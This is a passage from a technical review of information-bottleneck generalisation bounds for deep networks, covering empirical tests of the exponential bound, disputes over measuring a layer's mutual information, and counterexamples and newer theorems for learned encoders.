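| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 68.0% |
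| SVHN | 44.5% | 27.0% |

Galloway and colleagues emphasise the three datasets on which the bound held at about the expected rate. The other two are more informative. On SVHN, the bound failed in 73 per cent of cases at the end of training, when it should fail in at most 5 per cent, so the formula is not a valid 95 per cent bound for these networks. The trials share data and so are not independent, but this does not change the share that should pass on average. Chance error in the test accuracy, about one percentage point with 2,000 test images, is too small to explain the failures. Using an upper bound on the information should also have made the inequality easier to satisfy.

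One likely reason is that the fixed-cell assumption fails. The mean of each Gaussian depends on the training labels, so the representation is learned from the sample. The count of 2^(2^I(X;T)) rules also does not strictly apply, because a noisy layer does not sort inputs into separate cells, and a Gaussian output has infinitely many values that a classifier could label separately.

The pass rate rises among the best models. At the end of training, it reaches 94 per cent for SVHN models with at least 80 per cent test accuracy, and 96 per cent for CIFAR-10 models above a threshold of 87 per cent. Part of this rise is automatic, because training accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent and a model with 80 per cent test accuracy therefore cannot have a gap above 0.2. Selecting models this way also needs a test set, which a generalisation bound should make unnecessary. When Galloway and colleagues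 instead selected models with perfect training accuracy, the bound held during training in all the remaining cases on four datasets, although only 20 of these came from SVHN, and in 73 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10.

### How closely the bound tracks the gap

Where the bound holds, it is often close to the measured generalisation gap. For each dataset, Galloway and colleagues took the three most accurate models and reported the one with the smallest bound. In the first experiment, the CIFAR-10 model had a gap of 0.056 and a bound of 0.076, from 1,966 training examples. The SVHN model had a gap of 0.246 and a bound of 0.280. The MNIST model had no gap and a bound of 0.112, while the EuroSAT model did slightly better on new images than on its training set and had a bound of 0.256. All four bounds are below 0.5, the threshold for a useful bound in a two-way task.

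The bound also responded to regularisation, falling from 0.50 to 0.15 when the regularisation strength was raised from 0.1 to 1.0 on a EuroSAT task with 500 examples. The gap on test images with added noise fell with it, from 0.38 to 0.10. Galloway and colleagues note that the bound exceeded the noisy gap by coincidence, since they chose the amount of noise.

They then replaced the true training labels with random ones, which a good measure should detect because nothing learned from random labels can generalise. For a two-layer network that fitted all 1,000 EuroSAT training labels, the bound rose from 0.90 with true labels to 1.98 with random ones. Both values rely on an information estimate above the log n cut-off. The values based on the lower estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.54. So the measure did detect the random labels, but its proportional increase was far too small to reflect the difference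 between a gap of 0.025 and one of 0.5.

With stronger regularisation the network fitted only 71 per cent of the random labels, and its gap of 0.213 exceeded the bound of 0.155. Galloway and colleagues call this a surprisingly good approximation and say that the bound need not hold here, since the training and test labels come from different distributions. But if the test labels were random too, the distributions would match and test accuracy would still be 50 per cent on average, so the gap would be the same and the bound would still be too small. This kind of failure is to be expected when a representation adapts to the training labels.

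Comparing how well the network fitted true and random labels could still help someone without a test set decide when to distrust the bound. On some tasks the network fitted true labels noticeably better only at high values of the bound, while on others the difference appeared at low values. Among the EuroSAT tasks, the bound failed most often on those where the difference appeared at the lowest values.

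The bound has mixed success at ranking models by their generalisation gap. Galloway and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Among models with perfect training accuracy in the first experiment, the correlation between the bound and the gap ranged from 0.19 on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 on FashionMNIST. When they pooled all nine FashionMNIST tasks, the bound scored 0.33 and training accuracy alone scored −0.02. Within single tasks, however, training accuracy did better on average on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.85 against 0.75 for the bound. A valid upper bound does not have to rank models well, since gaps of 0.01 and 0.29 are both compatible with a bound of 0.30. But ranking matters if the formula is to serve as an indicator where it fails as a bound, and training accuracy, a much simpler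 quantity, often ranks models better.

### What infinitely wide networks leave out

Galloway and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to ordinary networks, because infinitely wide networks approximate finite ones less well as the training set, regularisation or depth grows. They leave finite networks to future work, which may need other ways of estimating the information.

A more basic difference is that in the infinite-width limit the hidden layers do not learn new features, although the output adapts to the labels. Training in this limit is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture and the distribution of the starting weights fix that measure of similarity, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* notes that it stays constant during training. In Tishby's explanation of deep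 learning, hidden layers learn what to discard, so these experiments test the formula but not the process that is supposed to make it useful.

The spread of outputs across an ensemble makes I(X;T) finite, but a single trained network has no such spread. If it adds no noise and its inputs are continuous, I(X;T) can be infinite, which makes the bound vacuous.

Galloway and colleagues also trained on the full dataset at every step, so there was no variation between batches and no diffusion phase, which Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues rely on to prevent overfitting. The bound still held every time on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which weakens any argument that the lack of diffusion caused the failures on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

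## Whether a layer's mutual information can be measured, 2018 to 2026

The exponential bound is useful only if researchers can quantify I(X;T_l). Galloway and colleagues did so only for infinitely wide networks, and since 2018 researchers have disputed whether I(X;T_l) is informative at all about networks of finite width.

### The reported compression phase

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information the layers of a small network held about the input and the label during training. The network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, a binary label and tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins and calculated the mutual information between the input and the binned activations. Early in training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. They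 then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and credited it with the network's good generalisation.

If they were right, ordinary training would tighten the exponential bound by itself.

The main reply was *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019; first published as a conference paper in 2018). They reproduced the result, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU network also generalised well, but the information in its ReLU layers rose throughout training. A larger network trained on MNIST showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU under another estimator. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information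 Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, compared five activation functions and found that the binned information fell only with tanh.

Saxe and colleagues explain the difference with a single hidden neuron that computes tanh(wx) from a normally distributed input x. When the weight w is small, the activations lie close to zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins, so the binned information rises. When w is very large, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two end bins, so the binned information falls to about one bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the activations are zero, but the rest spread over more bins as w grows.

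The measured fall in mutual information, called compression, depends on where the bins are. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. They also found compression when they trained on the full dataset at every step, so it does not require the randomness that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby said caused it.

Compression did not track generalisation either. A tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed and still overfitted. Two linear networks showed similar information curves without compression, but one generalised well and the other overfitted badly. In a further linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the label. The network's information about those 70 rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input increased. A network can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant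 inputs without any fall in I(X;T_l).

### Why the true value stays constant

If a noiseless layer gives every input a different activation, T_l identifies the input, so H(X|T_l) is zero and

I(X;T_l) = H(X) − H(X|T_l) = H(X)

Tanh layers almost always give different inputs different activations. Tanh is strictly increasing, so a neuron gives two inputs x and x′ the same activation only if their weighted sums are equal, which requires w·(x − x′) = 0. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero for any two different inputs. A finite set of inputs has finitely many pairs, so the probability that any pair shares an activation is also zero. This is true even of a layer with one neuron, and the same reasoning then applies to the next layer.

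Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the published rises and falls must come from estimation error, because the true information was constant. Computers do round activations, but single precision corresponds to roughly 2^32 bins per neuron, compared with the 30 to 100 used in these experiments. When Saxe and colleagues binned at machine precision, most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, near the end of training, when tanh was so close to −1 or 1 that different values rounded to the same number.

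The mutual information I(X;T_l) between the input X and a layer's output T_l can be infinite when the inputs are continuous. Recording a number between 0 and 1 more precisely can take more bits, without limit, and a layer that maps such numbers one-to-one loses none of that information. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T_l) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the activation function is tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. Their theorem requires only that part of the input distribution has a continuous density. Ordinary ReLU can map a whole range of inputs to zero, so the information can be finite, but it may then change only in jumps as the weights change.

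### The same bound for every network

Suppose that a layer keeps all n training inputs distinct. An estimate that treats them as the only possible inputs, each equally likely, gives log₂ n bits. The exponential bound becomes

√( (2^(log₂ n) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ) = √( 1/2 + log(2/δ)/2n ) ≈ 0.71

This result does not depend on the weights or the training labels, so an untrained network and one that has memorised random labels both get 0.71. The published formula omits a factor of ln k. Restoring it gives 0.59 for two labels, which is above the 0.5 threshold for a useful bound in a two-way task, and 1.07 for ten labels, which is vacuous.

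Measuring fewer inputs can also make the estimate look better. The table is for a network that was trained on the 60,000 MNIST images and keeps every image distinct, with δ = 0.05.

| Images used for the estimate | Estimated I(X;T_l) | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.29 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 0.71 |

The network is the same in every row. The bound requires the true I(X;T_l), which here is the entropy of all the digit images that could occur. This entropy is very probably far above 15.9 bits, which would make the bound vacuous.

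### Adding noise

One remedy, used by Goldfeld and colleagues, is to add Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. Inputs with similar activations then become hard to tell apart, and I(X;T_l) is finite and depends on the weights. A little noise barely reduces accuracy. On MNIST, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average, compared with 50 at a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

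Estimating the information takes far more samples. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that their estimator's error shrinks like c^d/√n, where n here is the number of samples used for the estimate, d is the number of neurons in the layer and c is a constant. Any good estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. Under the theorem, four billion samples are needed to bring the error down to about 1.2 bits for the small network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. Goldfeld and colleagues used four million, having found that more made no difference. Even an error of 1.2 bits changes 2^I(X;T_l) by a factor of 2.2.

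Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that a layer's mutual information with the input is also finite under another kind of noise, Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random factor with mean 1. Their theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. Earlier work had covered ReLU.

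It is cheaper to train an ordinary network and add noise only when measuring it, but the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network that computes w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves every output unchanged, so the generalisation gap stays the same too. But if X is a standard normal variable and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the hidden neuron's measured information is

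I(X;T) = ½ log₂( 1 + w₁² / (c²σ²) )

With w₁ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 3.3 bits when c = 1 and 0.5 bits when c = 10. A large enough c would bring the measured information close to zero without improving the network. This doesn't work if the noise is part of the network, because the larger w₂ then amplifies the noise along with the signal.

Noise added only for measurement also breaks the data-processing inequality, so a deeper layer can appear to have more information about the input than the layer that feeds it.

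### Rounding the activations

A quantised network rounds its activations to a few levels and passes the rounded values to the next layer. The mutual information I(X;T_l) then equals the entropy of the rounded values, which anyone with a complete list of inputs and their probabilities can calculate exactly. Saxe and colleagues thought the information bottleneck might be more useful for such networks than for ordinary ones.

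Rounding a layer's activations merges few inputs when the layer is wide. Ten neurons with 8 bits each have 2^80 possible combinations of values, enough to keep 60,000 images apart, so an exact calculation can still return log₂ n for n images. Goldfeld and colleagues tried the coarsest possible binning, two bins per neuron, on a convolutional network for MNIST. The entropy stayed at about 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, the maximum for the 10,000 images they used.

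Binning an ordinary network after training raises a further problem, because the upper layers use the original activations and not the binned ones. A bound based on binned information therefore applies to a different network. Call the original network f, and let f′ be the same network with its layer rounded to the centres of the bins. Then

gap of f = gap of f′ + (expected loss of f − expected loss of f′) + (training loss of f′ − training loss of f)

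The last bracket is easy to measure. The bracket before it concerns new data, so without a test set it needs its own bound. If moving the activations by at most r changes the loss by at most Kr, for some constant K, the two brackets together add at most 2Kr. Widening the bins reduces the information but increases r. The corrected bound is useful only if some bin width keeps both small, and in a wide layer there may be no such bin width.

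Westphal and colleagues still use plain binning because they need an estimate at every stage of training, and better estimators are too slow for that. They are also interested in trends rather than exact values. Binning is reasonable for comparing curves, but a generalisation bound requires the value itself.

### Easily separated and tangled layers

Amjad and Geiger raised an objection that applies even if mutual information can be measured exactly. Invertible maps do not change mutual information, so it can be the same for a layer in which the classes are easy to separate and one in which they are hard to separate.

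Suppose inputs fall into four equally likely groups, two for each label. One layer gives the groups with label 0 the values 1 and 2, and those with label 1 the values 3 and 4. A second layer gives label 0 the values 1 and 3, and label 1 the values 2 and 4. Both layers carry two bits about the input and one bit about the label. A threshold at 2.5 classifies every input correctly from the first layer but does no better than guessing from the second.

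This does not disprove the exponential bound, but the bound has the same value for both layers, so it does not distinguish the layer that a simple classifier could use. Amjad and Geiger also describe networks that agree on every input that occurs but differ in how sharply they react to small distortions. The information is the same in each network, although a bound on the generalisation gap does not cover distorted inputs anyway.

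Some networks are invertible by design. Alomrani points out that I(X;T_l) is then the same in every layer, whatever the weights, yet such networks have matched the best results on standard benchmarks. Good generalisation therefore does not require I(X;T_l) to fall.

### What the binned curves were tracking

If the true information was constant, something else must have changed in the tanh networks. Goldfeld and colleagues identified this change as geometric compression, in which a layer's activations cluster around a few points.

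They illustrate this with one noisy tanh neuron. Its inputs are −3, −1 and 1, which share one label, and 3, which has the other. As training increases the weight, the four activations first move apart. The three with the same label then reach the lower limit of tanh one after another and merge. If the inputs are equally likely, the information falls from 2 bits when all four are distinguishable to 0.81 bits when only the two classes are. With more noise, the three activations are never distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls, even though the neuron is learning the same thing.

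In a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the mutual information between the input and a layer also rose as activations spread out and fell as they clustered. The entropy of the binned activations rose and fell similarly, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had been tracking clustering. The original curves are therefore meaningful as a record of clustering, but their values should not be used in the generalisation bound.

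The link between compression and generalisation was weak here too. The noisy tanh network reached 97 per cent test accuracy, but its test loss began to rise late in training while two of its layers were still compressing. When a penalty kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, compression almost vanished, test accuracy was 98 per cent and the test loss did not rise. Goldfeld and colleagues took this as evidence that compression may not cause generalisation, though the results come from a single small task.

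### Tighter clusters with more information

In those experiments, information fell as clusters tightened, but the two need not change together. Adilova and colleagues compared clustering and information at the end of training in about 500 networks, spanning eight architectures and five datasets of images and news articles. They measured clustering by the spread within each class relative to the distance between class centres, so a low score means tight clusters.

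In four of the eight set-ups, Adilova and colleagues used an encoder that learns how much Gaussian noise to add to each input's representation. The training objective penalises superfluous information, I(X;T_l|Y), and they varied the weight given to accuracy relative to this penalty. In the other four, they used Gaussian dropout with a fixed amount of noise and added a term that encouraged or discouraged clustering. They trained five networks with different random seeds at each setting.

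Networks with tighter clusters tended to have more information. The rank correlation between the clustering score and the information was −0.75 on training data for the learned-noise networks and −0.46 for the dropout networks. It was also negative (−0.54) for dropout networks that underfitted CIFAR-100, but positive (0.27 and 0.37) for two groups trained on SVHN, the second of which overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation influences both clustering and information, and leave a causal test to later work.

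Their simplified model shows how both signs can arise. Let each class's noiseless representations spread around its centre in two dimensions with variance s² in each direction, and let the encoder add noise of variance v². Then

I(X;T_l|Y) = log₂( 1 + s²/v² )

The information depends on the ratio of the two variances, while the visible spread of a class depends on their sum.

| s² | v² | Superfluous information | Visible variance per direction |
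|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 bits | 0.1 |

The clusters in the second row have a hundredth of the variance of those in the first, but the same information. The clusters in the third row are also tighter than those in the first, but have ten times the information. If the noise stays fixed and training pulls the representations together, information and spread both fall, as Goldfeld and colleagues observed. If the noise grows instead, information falls while the clusters loosen. Tight clusters in a plot are therefore not evidence that a bound based on mutual information is small.

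The study also found that the rank correlation between information and the generalisation gap itself was about 0.3 for the learned-noise networks and about 0.1 for the dropout networks, so information was at best a weak guide to the gap. These figures depend on the estimators. For the learned-noise networks, the training objective gives an upper limit on I(X;T_l|Y). For the dropout networks, Adilova and colleagues subtracted an estimate of H(T_l|X) from one of H(T_l). Both estimates tend to be too high, so the difference can be too high or too low, though the researchers argue that it is more likely to be too low.

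The estimates of I(X;T_l) for the dropout networks were several orders of magnitude larger than the logarithm of the number of classes. Even if I(X;T_l) were only 144 bits, the exponential bound would stay above 1 until the training set had more than 10^43 examples.

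## The counterexample of a learned encoder, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues examined whether a network would have to generalise well if a layer's information about the input could be measured and turned out to be small. They proved that low information does limit the generalisation gap when the encoder is fixed in advance, though far more weakly than in the exponential bound. They also found that low information does not guarantee any limit on the gap when the encoder is learned from the training set.

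### A proof for fixed encoders

Their theorem covers two labels, the error rate as the loss, and any discrete input with finite entropy H(X). It holds for every learning algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε once

n ≥ ( 2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

The theorem also applies to a hidden layer if its encoder is fixed before the training set is drawn. The layer's output T_l then replaces the input, and if the encoder is noiseless, the entropy H(T_l) equals I(X;T_l).

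The proof leaves out rare inputs and counts the ways of labelling the common ones, which each have probability at least some cut-off α. Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 1/α common inputs.

The next step is to limit the total probability of the rare inputs. The quantity −log₂ p(X) is never negative, and its mean is H(X). Markov's inequality states that such a quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so

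P(p(X) < α) ≤ H(X) / log₂(1/α)

Choosing α = 2^(−6H(X)/ε) makes the right-hand side ε/6.

Now take the rule h that training selects, and let h′ be the rule that agrees with h on common inputs and answers 0 on all rare ones. The gap of h splits into three parts:

gap of h = (expected loss of h − expected loss of h′) + gap of h′ + (training loss of h′ − training loss of h)

The proof keeps each of the three brackets below ε/3. The two rules differ only on rare inputs, so the first bracket is at most ε/6. The last bracket is at most the share of rare inputs in the training set. By Hoeffding's inequality, that share exceeds ε/3 with probability at most e^(−nε²/18). The middle bracket is the generalisation gap of a rule from a finite class. There are at most 2^(1/α) ways to label the common inputs, so the logarithm of the class's size is about 2^(6H(X)/ε), and the finite-class bound gives the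 theorem.

The published formula omits constant factors, which are about 3 for the first term and 18 for the second according to these steps. The journal version, *Sample complexity of classification with compressed input* (Hafez Kolahi, 2020), instead includes two unspecified constants in the bound.

The exponential bound has 2^H(X) where this theorem has 2^(6H(X)/ε). The table gives the number of examples each requires for a layer with one bit of information and δ = 0.05.

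| Largest gap allowed (ε) | Exponential bound | Theorem for fixed encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 16,000 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 0.1 | 285 | 10^20 |
| 0.01 | 28,445 | 4 × 10^184 |

With 50,000 examples, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about 0.45 for one bit and 0.80 for two bits, and it is vacuous for three or more. Removing one bit is no longer equivalent to doubling the data. It now divides the leading term by 2^(6/ε), which is 2^60 when ε is 0.1. Compression therefore greatly reduces the amount of data the theorem requires, but the initial requirement is more than any dataset can meet.

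### Why typical inputs do not remove the 1/ε

Tishby's argument avoids the 1/ε by assuming that nearly every input is typical, which is guaranteed only in the limit of very many parts. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that H(X) normally grows indefinitely as parts are added, but the exponential bound requires H(X) to stay below roughly log n. They put that ceiling at 30 bits or less for almost all current datasets.

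One could try to keep H(X) small by giving each part very little entropy. Their example has 2^30 independent parts, each equal to 1 with probability 2^(−30) and to 0 otherwise. The total entropy is about 31.4 bits. (They give 22, which is the value in natural units.) A typical input would have to contain exactly one 1, as this is the expected number. In fact the number of ones varies a good deal:

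| Ones in the input | Probability | −log₂ p(x) | Inputs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.4 bits | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.4 bits | 2^30 |
| 2 or more | 0.26 | 61.4 bits or more | at least 2^59 |

Only 37 per cent of inputs have a probability near 2^(−H(X)). The 2^31.4 most probable inputs carry only about 74 per cent of the probability, so about a quarter of new inputs fall outside any set of the size that Tishby's count allows. This happens even though each input has a billion parts, because the expected number of ones is only one.

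A finer analysis of inputs with many parts does little to rescue the argument. The proof uses Markov's inequality to show that −log₂ p(X) exceeds H(X)/ε with probability at most ε. If the input consists of very many independent and identically distributed parts, a 2017 theorem on sums of such variables improves this bound to 1 − e^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, the bound falls only from 0.1 to 0.095, and for smaller values the improvement is negligible.

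A hidden layer has the same difficulty even when the raw input is a typical image with thousands of bits of entropy. The exponential bound requires the layer to keep only a few bits, and a typical image does not guarantee that the few cells of such a layer are equally likely. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues trace the mistake to treating entropy as the number of bits needed to store any value, when it is only the average. A generalisation bound has to limit the total probability of inputs that need many more bits than the average.

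### A layer with one bit and 2^92 values

The 1/ε in the exponent might still be a weakness of the proof. To rule this out, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a distribution with a heavy tail. One common input has probability 1 − ε, and M rare inputs share the remaining ε equally. The entropy is

H(X) = h(ε) + ε log₂ M

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Because log₂ M is multiplied by ε, a huge number of rare inputs adds little to the entropy. Solving for M gives

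M = 2^((H(X) − h(ε))/ε)

With H(X) = 1 bit and ε = 0.01, there are about 2^92 rare inputs. (The paper gives 2^94, slightly more than its formula does.) If nothing connects the labels of different rare inputs, a learner can learn each label only by seeing that input. One draw in a hundred is a rare input, so it takes about 2^98 draws to see half of them.

A milder case shows the effect on the exponential bound at an ordinary sample size. H(X) is still one bit, but the rare inputs have a total probability of 0.05, so there are about 19,800 of them. The common input has label 0 and every rare input has label 1. A learner stores the labels of all the inputs it sees and answers 0 for the rest. After 50,000 examples it makes no training errors, but it has seen only about 12 per cent of the rare inputs, so its error rate on new data is about 0.044. The exponential bound with δ = 0.01 is 0.0085,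 about a fifth of the true gap. The bound fails here even without a learned encoder, because it covers only typical inputs, those with probability near 2^(−1), and this example has none.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest that their theorem, though loose, could still be used to compare problems that differ only in H(X). This works only if the theorem is about equally loose for each problem. A fair coin also has one bit of entropy, and a few hundred examples are enough to learn any labelling of its two sides. Two layers with the same information can therefore differ in difficulty by a factor of more than 2^80, although the theorem gives the same number for both.

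### The encoder that memorises

In the heavy-tailed examples, the stored-label rule errs only on rare inputs, so its gap is at most the probability of the tail. With a learned encoder, the gap can be as large as the error rate of random guessing.

Take a task with two equally common labels in which each input has one correct label. After seeing the training set, choose the encoder

φ_l(x) = y_i if x is the training input x_i, and 0 if x is not in the training set

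and let the classifier output T_l unchanged. Its training error is zero. On a new input it answers 0, which is right half the time, so the gap is about 0.5. Yet T_l has only two values, so I(X;T_l) is at most one bit. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the exponential bound is at most 0.0085.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues specified this encoder only on the training inputs. For all other inputs they relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out guarantees about unseen inputs without some assumption about the task. Setting the output to 0 on those inputs completes the example and makes the gap easy to calculate. If all |X| possible inputs are equally likely, a new input is missing from the training set with probability about e^(−n/|X|), and half of the missing inputs have label 1. The expected gap is therefore ½e^(−n/|X|). The table uses n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01.

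| Possible inputs | I(X;T_l) | Superfluous information | Exponential bound | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 0.05 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.0080 | 0.495 |
| 500,000 | 0.28 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.0081 | 0.452 |
| 50,000 | 0.90 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.0085 | 0.184 |
| 12,500 | 1.00 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.0085 | 0.009 |

The bound is smallest when the gap is largest. With five million possible inputs, the layer nearly always outputs 0 for a new input, so it carries almost no information about that input and cannot classify it. The gap shrinks to the size of the bound only when the training set is about four times as large as the set of possible inputs. Images have so many possible inputs that the gap stays at about 0.5 for any feasible n, while the exponential bound falls towards zero.

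Conditioning on the label does not help. Superfluous information is never greater than I(X;T_l), so substituting it for I(X;T_l) in the formula makes the bound even smaller. Its estimate from the training set is exactly zero, because T_l equals the label there.

Estimated from the training set, I(X;T_l) and I(Y;T_l) are both one bit, so the layer appears to keep everything about the label and nothing else, which is ideal by the bottleneck's standard. The true I(Y;T_l) is close to zero. The encoder would therefore score poorly on an objective computed from the true distribution, but a learner can compute the objective only from the sample.

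The exponential bound leaves out the number of ways to choose the cells. An unrestricted encoder can sort n distinct training inputs into two cells in 2^n ways, and with that number, the finite-class bound is about √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 for any n. This is above the actual gap of 0.5, so the bound holds, but it is useless.

Ordinary training may never produce such an encoder, and the example does not suggest that it does. But a large enough network can approximate an encoder that treats training inputs differently from all others, as Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) note in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*. They also cite an experiment in which a standard image network learned random labels for CIFAR-10 perfectly and then scored 10 per cent on new images, which is chance. A guarantee therefore has to use some property that separates the networks that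 memorise from those that generalise, and I(X;T_l) alone cannot separate them. Kawaguchi and colleagues accept the counterexample, and their theorem for learned encoders excludes it by adding the encoder-data information, I(φ_l;S).

### Encoders learned from other data

The counterexample requires the encoder to depend on S. Many practical networks have an encoder that does not. An engineer might take layers that someone else trained on a large public image collection, freeze them, and train only a few new layers on a small private dataset. The cells are then fixed before the private data arrive, even though they were learned. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound for this case that is linear in the superfluous information and not exponential in I(X;T_l):

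gap ≲ √( (I(X;T_l|Y) + 1) / n )

This seems to contradict the heavy-tailed example, which also has a fixed encoder. With 2^92 rare inputs of total probability 0.01, all labelled 1, the superfluous information is about 0.92 bits. At a billion examples the formula gives about 0.00004, while the learner that stores labels still has a gap of 0.01. The theorem can be true only because ≲ omits quantities that depend on the distribution, and here they must make the bound more than 200 times larger. Apart from logarithmic factors, these quantities approach constants only as n tends to infinity. The linear form therefore describes how the bound eventually behaves for a given distribution, but does not guarantee a small gap at a given sample size for every layer that keeps little information.

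### Features learned without labels

The memorising encoder copies labels, so for cases where no other dataset is available, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggested learning compressed features from the inputs alone, for example with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. They left the analysis to future work.

Hiding the labels from the encoder does not remove the problem. Bansal and colleagues describe an encoder r that is learned without labels and happens to separate the classes well. A second encoder, r′, also built without labels, gives the same output as r on the training inputs and a string of zeros on everything else. A simple classifier trained on r′ fits the training set exactly as well as one trained on r, but it can do no better than chance on new inputs. With two balanced classes, the gap is again about 0.5 and I(X;T_l) is close to zero.

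They did prove a bound for features learned without labels, but with further assumptions. Their method is a thought experiment that can also be run. Replace a small fraction η of the training labels with random ones, retrain the simple classifier, and score it against the original labels. The generalisation gap is then at most the sum of three quantities:

- the robustness gap, which is the training accuracy lost by adding the noise;
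- the rationality gap, which is the accuracy on wrongly labelled training inputs minus the accuracy on new inputs;
- the memorisation gap, which is the accuracy on the whole noisy training set minus the accuracy on its wrongly labelled inputs.

Negative values count as zero. The theorem limits the memorisation gap to

(1/η) √( C / 2n )

where C measures how much the classifier's mistakes reveal about the label noise. It is never more than the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, and it does not depend on the complexity of the encoder, even if the encoder was trained on the same inputs.

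The encoder r′ has a large rationality gap, meaning that a learner using it does better on an input when given a wrong label than when given none. A training input with a wrong label still gets a useful representation and is often classified correctly, while a new input gets zeros. Bansal and colleagues argue that sensible training methods do not behave this way. They also prove that such a learner can be turned into a more accurate one, though this requires retraining for every new input.

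With 5 per cent label noise, the bound was non-vacuous for some networks. A linear classifier on frozen features from SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image, reached 92 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its generalisation gap was 2 percentage points, and the bound was about 16. When all the training labels were random, the same kind of classifier fitted only 22 per cent of them, so freezing the features had removed most of the capacity to memorise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, a later version of SimCLR had a gap of 0.6 points and a bound of 48. The bound was vacuous for three other CIFAR-10 networks.

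The rationality gap has to be measured on test data or assumed to be small, so the bound does not give a guarantee from the training set alone. It also contains no I(X;T_l) term. The bound is tighter when the classifier on top is simpler, and a frozen encoder that keeps every bit of the input can give an equally tight bound as one that compresses.

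## The 2023 theorem for learned encoders

A network usually learns all its layers together from the same labelled examples, so its encoder is neither frozen nor trained without labels. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound for this case. Training may choose any encoder, but the bound increases with how much the chosen encoder reveals about the training set.

### The two theorems

Their first theorem is for an encoder that does not depend on S. With probability at least 1 − δ,

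gap ≤ G_3 √( (I(X;T_l|Y) ln 2 + G_2) / n ) + G_1 / √n

The main theorem is for an encoder learned from S. It holds for any list of layers chosen in advance:

gap ≤ min over l of [ G_3 √( ((I(X;T_l|Y) + I(φ_l;S)) ln 2 + G_2) / n ) + G_1 / √n ]

The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural units. G_1, G_2 and G_3 differ between layers and contain everything else, such as the number of labels, the largest possible loss and δ. In the main theorem, G_1 and G_2 are somewhat larger, and G_1 also grows with the square root of I(φ_l;S). Apart from that growth, Kawaguchi and colleagues treat all three as constants, up to logarithmic factors, as n grows. Leaving out all three gives the short forms of the two bounds in the earlier sections.

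Twenty bits of information add about a million to the numerator of the exponential bound, but only about 14 to the numerator of this one. The proof for a fixed encoder shows why the increase is smaller.

### Frequencies instead of labellings

The layers above T_l receive only its value. All inputs with the same value t and the same label y therefore have the same loss, ℓ(t,y), and the gap depends only on how often each pair occurs:

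gap = Σ ℓ(t,y) ( p(t,y) − p̂(t,y) )

Here p(t,y) is the probability of the pair and p̂(t,y) is its share of the training set. In the earlier example with eight inputs, layer 2 puts inputs 1 and 2 in one cell, which has probability 0.25. If only 20 of 100 training examples fall in that cell and the classifier mislabels it, the cell adds 0.05 to the gap. If a classifier makes no training errors, any gap comes from pairs missing from the training set.

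The proof of the exponential bound counts the two-way labellings of K cells. There are 2^K of them, which adds K ln 2 to the numerator. The proof here doesn't need that count, because p − p̂ is the same whatever the upper layers do with the cells. It only has to bound K differences at once, which adds ln K by the union bound.

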